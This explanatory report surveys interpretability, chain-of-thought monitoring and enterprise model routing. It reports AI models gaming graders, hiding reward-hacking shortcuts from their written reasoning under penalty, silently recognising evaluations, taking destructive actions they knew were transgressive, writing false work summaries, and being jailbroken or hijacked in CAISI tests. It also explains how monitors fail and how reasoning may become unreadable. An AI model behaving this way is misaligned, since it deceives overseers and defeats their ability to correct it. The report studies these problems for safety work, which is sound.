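Some findings also help researchers study other models. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same broad structure for addition in Haiku and in their smaller research model, so someone who studies a third model knows what to look for but still has to test whether it is there. A company that uses a closed model through its developer's service can't do this work because it has neither the weights nor the activations. It depends on the developer to repeat the work after every major update.

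### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether features help with the practical task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. The team compared features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The probe has the same form as Epic's first sepsis model, but its inputs are activations instead of items from a patient's record. It learns from prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

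Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and another 3,850 from other sources. This last group included jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training set, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

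Features did worse on the new kinds of prompt. The team had expected them to do better, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Much worse; couldn't fit the training examples | Worse than the probe |
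| About 20 features | Good | Distinctly worse than the probe |

Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had evidently lost some of the information about harmful intent.

The features helped in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have relied on this difference, so the team corrected the data before the comparison, which may have helped the probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can find such flaws too. They also found that, on average across their data sets, classifiers built on features did worse than ordinary logistic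 regression in every setting they tried.

The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test how well features describe a model, because even a perfect set of features might not beat a probe trained for the task. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that the decision also rested on several other failed applications and on known defects of the features. He argued that if the features were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

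The experiment gives companies good reason to use a probe when they know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. Probes take little compute, and Smith and colleagues expect them to be useful for monitoring the most advanced models. But a probe for harmful intent won't detect a problem nobody has thought of, and it doesn't explain how the model produces its answer.

### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

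By 2026 Anthropic was using features to search for problems in new models before release. It published the results in its system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search through records of the model's training. The search flagged records in which a feature was in the top 1% of its activations, and found episodes of manipulation and bypassing security. In one example, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

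That label summarises the kind of text that activates the feature. It doesn't show that the model felt guilty. A rough label can still be good enough, because it only has to help a person find a record worth reading. The search also avoids much of the labour of circuit tracing, since nobody has to work through a graph for every answer.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware that these actions were transgressive. This finding depends on the researchers having interpreted the activations correctly. If they did, telling the model more clearly what is forbidden may not help much.

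Anthropic has also used these tools to find out whether its models can tell when they are being tested. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 reports hidden signs of this in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. The model almost never mentioned it in writing, so a tester with black-box access would have missed most of the signs. It affected how the model presented its work, for example with more hedging, but not the code itself. Anthropic similarly reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

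Outsiders can't repeat these measurements without access to the model's activations. The tools also haven't removed the need to watch what models do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the accompanying card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

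### The dispute over interpretability's value

Amodei considers interpretability urgent because behaviour alone can't show whether a model is deceptive. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers to questions about its intentions. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would detect a wide range of faults, and in April 2025 he expected one within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he called for more research, laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on exports of AI chips to China.

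Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The 2026 system cards show that its tools find some problems, but a list of discoveries can't show what share of all the problems the tools found. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, while Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model.

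Nanda no longer believes that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Supporters argue that a model can fake its answers more easily than its internal calculations. Nanda replies that they hold the study of behaviour to a much stricter standard than the study of internals. Superposition and errors in the tools make it very hard to prove that a network contains no deceptive mechanism, because researchers could always have missed one. He doubts that any current approach could provide high reliability for AI far more intelligent than people, though he says large numbers of AI researchers might find a breakthrough.

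He still wants interpretability as one layer among several. The others include reading a model's written reasoning, asking many copies of it the same question and looking for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt it to misbehave. Suppose an internal check and a behavioural check each catch 70% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, together they miss only 9% ($0.3 \times 0.3$). If they fail on the same models, they still miss 30%. The value of a modest tool therefore depends on whether it catches cases the others miss, and a model that recognises a test without saying so may be one such case.

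AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects trying to explain AI models piece by piece. It compares them to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and the article argues that a one-paragraph summary of the model's behaviour would probably leave out the unusual cases, where risks often arise. It also points to the field's poor record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a model with 70 billion weights that were involved in one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

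The compression argument is strong against attempts to explain a whole model but weaker against explanations of single decisions, which can leave out most of the network. Even these explanations have trouble with unusual cases, as when Haiku answered 91 instead of the expected 92. The commentary's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend after the 2026 system cards. The commentary recommends studying patterns across many units that correspond to broad traits such as honesty, which researchers can then strengthen or suppress. This approach also requires access to the activations and is closer to probing than to circuit tracing.

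Blind tests could settle part of the dispute. In one that Amodei describes, a team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But Marks, who worked on the experiment, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's activations, had also worked well.

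## Gemini 4 Argon: relying on the reasoning a model writes down

Researchers needed hours to trace one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers through the network. Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which a person can read in minutes. Developers now rely on this text to catch misbehaviour. On 13 October 2026, Google published a safety account of its model Gemini 4 Argon that included a warning from a different, smaller training run. A mistake in that run penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and the model learned to write less about its shortcuts but kept taking them.

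### Why developers read the reasoning

Chains of thought began as a way to get better answers. A language model makes only one pass through its layers for each token, so it can work out more if it writes down intermediate results and builds on them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model first writes that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

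The text is also convenient for oversight because it is in plain language and the model produces it for every request anyway. Reading it takes little effort compared with interpretability research. It can also reveal things that a record of actions doesn't. Suppose the airline's agent pays a refund and enters "cancelled flight" as the reason. The payment log looks normal, but the model might have written in its reasoning that the flight was not cancelled and that the payment tool rejects other reasons.

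Nobody at the airline could read 100,000 chains of thought a month, so a second language model usually reads them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as one model inspecting another's reasoning and flagging what it finds. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a unique opportunity because people can search it for an intent to misbehave. It also warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the reasoning may not stay readable.

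### What happened in Google's training run

When developers train a model with rewards, a program scores its solutions. Sometimes the model can earn a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a test that its code fails instead of fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, and developers often penalise it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

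*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the detailed figures. The passage describes "an existing small training run, not part of any production model", so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

| What Google measured | Change during training | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% | The frequency of those words at the start |
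| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% | The level of those signs at the start |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All shortcuts at that point in training |

The share of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 28% during training, much less than the 61% fall in the words it spent on them. The model mentioned about 89 of every 100 shortcuts it took at the start and about 64 at the end, so the number it took silently rose from about 11 to 36. The words could fall faster than the mentions because a model can still mention a shortcut in one sentence instead of five.

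The total number of shortcuts probably grew as well. If it rose in line with the signs in the solutions, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. About 80 of these would be open and 46 silent, four times as many silent ones as before. The other reading doesn't fit these figures, because if open shortcuts had fallen by 61%, from 89 to 35, a silent share of 36.4% would mean a total of only about 54. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the problem was getting worse.

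Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning so that the penalty could no longer act on it. In that run, the words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. However, this evidence comes from one small run, and the signs in the solutions measure shortcuts only indirectly. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

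### Why a penalty on the text changes the text

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever the developer meant the score to encourage. Suppose a coding model gets 1 point when its program passes the tests. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The developer deducts 0.7 points, either when the reasoning mentions a shortcut or when the model takes one.

| Behaviour | Average score if the penalty is for the mention | Average score if the penalty is for the shortcut |
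|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut, unmentioned shortcuts score highest and become more common. Training will reinforce these omissions even if the model never plans to deceive, provided it sometimes leaves out the mention, as Google's model already did in 11.2% of its shortcuts. Penalizing the shortcut itself makes honest work score highest, because leaving out the mention no longer raises the score.

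The second kind of penalty works only if the developer can detect the shortcut without reading the model's reasoning. The reasoning is most valuable as evidence when nothing else reveals the shortcut, but that is also when a developer will be most tempted to penalise what the model wrote.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had tested this deliberately in 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, where it learned to make tests pass without doing the work, and used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for these shortcuts. GPT-4o caught 95% of two common kinds when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it could see only the model's actions. When the researchers then penalised reasoning that GPT-4o flagged, the model still took many shortcuts, but its reasoning stopped revealing them. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning,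 even if that means giving up some improvement in behaviour. Google's run shows that a developer can also create this pressure unintentionally.

### How often models mention a hint

A model's written reasoning can omit important causes of its answer even when nobody has penalised the reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another put the answer in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

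When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to a summary of the results by Barez and colleagues.

The reasoning sometimes also contained a false justification. In one example, a trigonometry question came with the hint "the answer is 4", and the model wrote several steps of invented arithmetic that ended in 4. Like Haiku's description of carrying the 1, the steps looked like ordinary working. Barez and colleagues also describe models that write down a mistake and then correct it without saying so. A model might write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm but calculate the perimeter with the correct value, 13 cm, so a reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

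### Does the reasoning have to be complete?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation by itself. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it leaves out no relevant cause. One way to test whether the answer depends on a statement in the reasoning is to replace the statement with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that statement.

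The paper's main concern is misplaced trust in chains of thought. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign. If the car then outputs reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead, engineers may look for the fault in the wrong place. The paper recommends continuing to use chains of thought for communication, but checking them by other means, such as changing the model's activations, before relying on them as explanations.

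*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that any description of a large parallel calculation in words has to leave something out, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. The paper also warns that developers who try to improve hint-test scores may teach models to mention hints without making the written reasoning reflect what drives the models' decisions. This criticism of the hint tests is fair, but it doesn't excuse the invented trigonometry, which was false as well as incomplete.

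METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that a monitor needs enough information to notice dangerous behaviour, which is much less than a full account of the model's reasoning. Sabotage and similar plans probably involve enough steps that a model does better if it writes some of them down. Anthropic's hints were so simple that the models could understand them in a single pass and didn't need to write about them.

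To test this, METR gave three models mathematics questions that they had got wrong in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One harder clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR then measured how likely each model was to work out a clue without writing anything. If the probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning.

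METR found only three runs, out of 21,272 with clues of this kind, in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. The models sometimes misdescribed where the answer came from, but METR counted such a run as acceptable if the reasoning showed the main steps. The models were unreliable even on hard clues under the stricter rule that the reasoning must mention the clue.

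METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether an answer had come from a clue, giving it the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which often didn't appear in the reasoning. o3 probably caught these runs because a correct answer to a very hard question looks suspicious when the written steps don't lead to it.

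These results are strong, but the test conditions contributed to them. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues more often. Real misbehaviour is also much rarer than clue use in this test, which causes the same problem as with sepsis alerts. If 1 in 1,000 of the airline's 100,000 monthly requests involved serious misbehaviour, a monitor with these error rates would catch 99 of the 100 cases but also raise about 3,800 false alarms.

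Later work supports the distinction between easy and hard tasks. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated an earlier experiment on 11 models from six families. The rate at which the models followed a hint without mentioning it was well above the baseline for simple hints, but close to the baseline for hints that required calculation.

Some harmful behaviour is easy, however. *Why do models task game* finds that when models misrepresent the work they have done, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. Typically, the model writes only that it will now summarise its work, then gives a false summary. If the airline's agent reported that it had checked a ticket when it hadn't, its reasoning might contain nothing for a monitor to flag. To catch the false report, the airline would have to compare it with the agent's log.

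### How well monitors worked in 2026

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to find security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

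For the smallest model, the jury's verdict matched the human one in 42% of 59 cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched in 53%. Across all three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. When the researchers told it to require quotations from the code as evidence, it accepted almost no analyses.

In one case the model claimed that hidden null characters could make a program reserve too little memory. In the C programming language, a null character marks the end of text. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the danger didn't exist. The jury accepted the model's analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

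The jury's failure doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. In the null-character case, the jury believed a bad argument. Li and colleagues found a direction in the smallest model's activations that was associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the answer. Checking a security analysis is harder than spotting a stated plan to cheat, so the 42% figure doesn't predict how well monitors will do at the easier task.

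A monitor's success can also be misleading. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answers. The result therefore gives no evidence that reading the reasoning helped.

Other measurements also depend heavily on the set-up. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites MonitorBench, a 2026 set of tests in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it. It also cites a study in which the benefit of reading the reasoning depended substantially on how strong the monitor was and whether it could see the original prompt. A detection rate for chain-of-thought monitoring therefore means little unless the task and monitor are specified. Brodsky (2026), in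 *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. If that holds up, the 95% that Baker and colleagues measured may be too optimistic for misbehaviour that leaves few traces in a model's actions.

### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

METR's argument depends on the assumption that models need to write in order to do hard things. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could weaken this assumption. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought. The second is controllability, meaning a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains.

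Better text prediction in base models and some architecture changes make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Training with rewards or on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls the measures of these two abilities imperfect but concludes that together they indicate its kind of monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. Having either ability doesn't mean a model will hide anything. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on controllability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

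The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). Its pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

A new architecture could change the situation more abruptly than gradual improvement. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". This technique generally passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so more of the work happens without text. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, objected that it could make monitoring difficult or impossible. The effect on monitoring depends on how many steps a model can complete between tokens. A task that required written reasoning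 in METR's 2025 experiment might not require it in such a model, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI has its own strong reason to preserve monitorability, which it describes as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Google says that it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and gives the accidental run as an example of why. This practice removes one source of pressure on the reasoning, provided that Google also checks its training software for similar accidents. But it doesn't cover changes in architecture, where keeping the reasoning readable could mean giving up a more capable design.

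## AT&T: replacing expensive models with cheap ones

AT&T, the American telecom company, processed about 8 billion tokens a day with AI in 2025 and about 45 billion a day by July 2026. To keep its bill from growing just as fast, it began sending easier work to cheaper models, many of them open-weight. In August 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that open-weight models answered 40% of employees' requests, and that costs had fallen by as much as 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks while quality had dropped by 2%. But a company that keeps swapping models has to find out how each new one fails, and the most serious failures may be too rare to noticeably change average quality.

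### How AT&T moved its work

Mark Austin, a vice president in AT&T's data office, explains the strategy in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*. Open models generally trail the best closed ones by six to ten months, so an open model should now be able to do work that AT&T gave to a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps with a slightly different prompt. AT&T reviewed its 150 or so AI applications, found that those running on such older closed models used about a quarter of its tokens, and is now moving them to open models. Seven applications didn't need generative AI because they mostly sort things into a few categories, which older kinds of machine learning can do more cheaply.

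The open models come from Nvidia, Meta and Google. AT&T doesn't use models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot but is evaluating the risks, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. AT&T's software developers still use the most advanced closed models for complex code.

The 40% is a share of employees' queries, which AT&T wants to raise to between 60% and 70% in the coming years. The figures Austin gave Fierce Network are shares of tokens, with 25% to 40% this year and a target of 65% to 70%. The two measures can differ widely because one long coding session may use as many tokens as thousands of short questions.

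The reported savings also vary by source. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026), AT&T's chief data and AI officer, writes that the company is cutting AI costs by "as much as 90%". The 56% figure was a maximum for certain tasks, but Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes it as a cut in AT&T's whole AI bill. Austin, by contrast, says that total costs have stayed relatively flat. If they had stayed exactly flat while use grew from 8 to 45 billion tokens a day, the average cost per token would have fallen by about 82%.

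The 56% and the 2% concern tools for employees, not the software that runs the phone network. AT&T has a separate project for telecom work. Its OTel models are versions of Google's Gemma 4 that it trained further on industry material, because general models often got telecom questions wrong. Markus hopes that AI will transform how AT&T automates network operations. A 2% loss that is acceptable in employee tools may not be acceptable there, because a bad summary of some code might waste ten minutes of a developer's time, while a bad command to network equipment could cut off customers.

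### How the router chooses

AT&T's model router sits in a gateway, a single entry point through which requests reach all of the company's models. In outline, it works like this:

1. The router estimates which models can handle the request. AT&T scores its routing decisions on thousands of benchmark tasks.
2. It compares prices, including those that different cloud companies charge.
3. It checks how much of the conversation the current model has in its cache, a store of text that the model has already processed.
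4. It weighs expected quality against cost and speed, and picks a model. If an open model is unlikely to be good enough, it escalates to a premium one.
5. It repeats the process at every turn, so the model can change partway through a session.

A simple rule for the fourth step would give each model $m$ a value

$$V_m = q_m - \lambda c_m$$

and pick the highest. Here $q_m$ is the expected quality, $c_m$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is the amount of quality the company will give up to save a dollar. Benchmarks can supply $q_m$, but somebody at the company has to choose $\lambda$.

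The cache matters because a chatbot or agent normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. Cached text costs about a tenth of the usual price, and a new model starts without the cache. Suppose a coding session has reached 200,000 tokens. The premium model charges $5 per million input tokens and the cheap one charges $1.

| Turns still to come | Stay with the premium model | Switch to the cheap model |
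|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | $0.30 | $0.24 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $0.38 |

The cheap model costs more at first because it has to process all 200,000 tokens at full price. Switching saves money overall only from the third turn, so the router has to predict how long the session will last. The table leaves out the answers, new text and the extra fee some providers charge for storing text.

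A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model cost more than twice as much per token for new input, but less for output and much less for cached text. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

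### What Uber and Pinterest saved

Uber spent its annual AI budget in the first three months of 2026. In Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, one of its engineers breaks the bill into six factors:

$$\text{spend} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{turns}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{requests}}{\text{turn}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{request}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{token}}$$

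A cheaper model mainly lowers the last factor, but Uber's best-known saving came from the others. With the model held fixed, Uber measured a 52% fall in cost per session from the June peak. It had shortened long conversations automatically at 400,000 tokens, lowered the default amount of reasoning and kept text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes. It had also stopped loading descriptions of every available tool into every session. Those descriptions could add 50,000 to 70,000 tokens before an engineer typed anything.

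Gergely thinks open models were probably Uber's biggest single source of savings. They may have cut the total bill, and Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that Uber's technology chief listed experiments with them as one factor. But the 52% figure can't be evidence for this, because it compares a model with itself.

Uber does switch models for its automated agents, after testing them on its own work. To choose a model for the agent that reviews code changes, engineers collected real changes with known bugs. They measured precision $P$ (the share of the agent's warnings that were right) and recall $R$ (the share of bugs it found), and combined them into the score $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The most expensive open model cost $0.30 per review, while closed models cost between $0.50 and $2.50. According to Gergely, Uber runs such benchmarks every week because the best choice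 keeps changing.

Pinterest reports the largest saving. Its chief executive, William Ready, told investors that a transaction on open models cost less than 8% of what it would on comparable closed models. He also said the open models worked better for Pinterest because the company could train them further on its own data.

| Company | What became cheaper | Saving | Compared with | Reported quality |
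|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Coding and some other advanced tasks | Up to 56% | Before it used the router | 2% lower |
| Uber | One agent session | 52% | The June peak, same model | Maintained or improved |
| Pinterest | One transaction | More than 92% | Comparable closed models | Better for its own uses |

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Pinterest's is a cost per transaction, so it may not include the further training.

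### What an average score hides

The press reports don't specify how AT&T measured the 2% figure. Suppose a company runs 100 tasks and its quality score falls from 100 to 98. Very different changes could produce that score. Every answer might be slightly worse, which few employees would mind, or 98 answers might be as good as before and two useless. The new model might also be 5% better at summaries, which make up 80 of the tasks, and 30% worse at changing code, which makes up the other 20.

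Differences between types of tasks can be large. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with two closed American ones.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary-school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
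| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

On these four tests, GLM-5.2 averages 77% and GPT-5.5 averages 88%. Choosing GLM-5.2 would make almost no difference to a company that needs help with mathematics, but it would nearly halve the score for one that rewrites old software. PortBench is also the only one of the four tests that CAISI keeps private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, though PortBench could also be harder.

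A model can also behave differently in different languages. CAISI measured how far Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found about 26% agreement in Chinese but 7% in English. A company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of this. In its advice on attacks against agents, CAISI recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the total.

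A breakdown by task still treats all failures alike. In Uber's $F_1$ score, a missed spelling mistake in an error message counts as much as a missed security hole. If a cheap model causes one more disaster in every 1,000 tasks, its average success rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to change which model a router picks under the simple rule above.

### How many tasks a comparison takes

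Suppose the old model fails seriously in 0.1% of tasks, for instance by deleting a customer's records, and the new model does so in 0.2%. To detect the difference, a company has to run enough tasks that chance is unlikely to explain it. The usual formula for the number of tasks per model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ means that two equally reliable models would wrongly appear different only 5% of the time (the significance level). Setting $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). Then

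$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.001996 + 0.000999)}{0.001^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

In a test of that size, the company would expect about 24 serious failures from the old model and 47 from the new one. If it ran only 1,000 tasks on each model, it would expect one from the old model and two from the new one. In about 39% of these smaller tests, the new model would have no more serious failures than the old one, even though it is worse.

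By comparison, detecting a fall in the ordinary success rate from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800 tasks per model. A benchmark with a few thousand tasks can therefore measure a two-point drop in the success rate fairly well but still miss a doubling of serious failures.

Running both models on the same tasks helps if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the new model fails on every task the old one does, about 8,000 tasks are enough. A company can also pick tasks on which disasters are more likely, but then the results won't show how often disasters happen in normal use.

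### The testing bill

At Uber's prices, 23,500 code reviews would cost about $7,000 with the most expensive open model and $59,000 with the most expensive closed one. Someone also has to check the results for serious failures. At five minutes each, 47,000 reviews would take one person about two years to check. A language model could do this faster, but the jury of models that Li and colleagues tested missed most of the incorrect security analyses.

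Testing each additional or replacement model takes another 23,500 tasks. Interpretability researchers would also have to start over with each replacement. A company with 150 applications, like AT&T, would need about 3.5 million tasks to test one new model in all of them. Repeating the two-model comparison every week for just one application would cost about $3.4 million a year, not including the cost of checking the results. Measuring precision and recall takes far fewer tasks, which makes weekly testing affordable but leaves rare failures unmeasured.

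A model may behave differently when it continues work that another model began, so a router that switches models partway through a session creates more combinations to test. With five models, there are 20 possible switches from one model to another.

Large companies can recover these costs more easily. Moving from a $2.50 review to a $0.30 one saves $2.20, so the $66,000 test pays for itself after about 30,000 reviews. That would take 11 days for a company that runs a million reviews a year, but two and a half years for one that runs 1,000 a month, and by then both models would probably be obsolete. Small hospitals face a similar problem when they test Epic's sepsis model.

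### Who pays for a rare failure

The company that switches gets the savings, but other people may bear much of the cost of a failure. Suppose the airline's refund agent handles 100,000 requests a month, and a cheaper model saves 5p on each, or £5,000 a month. If serious failures rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of requests, there are 100 more of them a month. If each one costs the airline £30 in compensation and staff time and the customer £170 for a missed trip, the airline is £2,000 a month better off and its customers are £17,000 worse off. An honest router with $\lambda$ set to the airline's own costs would still recommend the switch.

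Whether a model is open or closed also affects who can share the loss. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) notes that providers of closed models may offer contractual assurances that open alternatives can't. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, a company that runs a downloaded model itself has to manage its own access controls, logging, monitoring and red-teaming. The price per token doesn't include these costs.

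### Safety tests of cheap and expensive models

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has published the main government comparisons. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tests of agent hijacking are the most relevant to a company that uses agents. CAISI explains that in hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. A hijacked agent might send the attacker its user's private data.

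| Open-weight model | Hijacking | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow the attacker | Answered 94% with a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No successful hijacking with public attacks | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build working attacks in agent tasks |
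| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No results published | Safeguards didn't prevent attempts at cyberattacks |

The first row comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and the last from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

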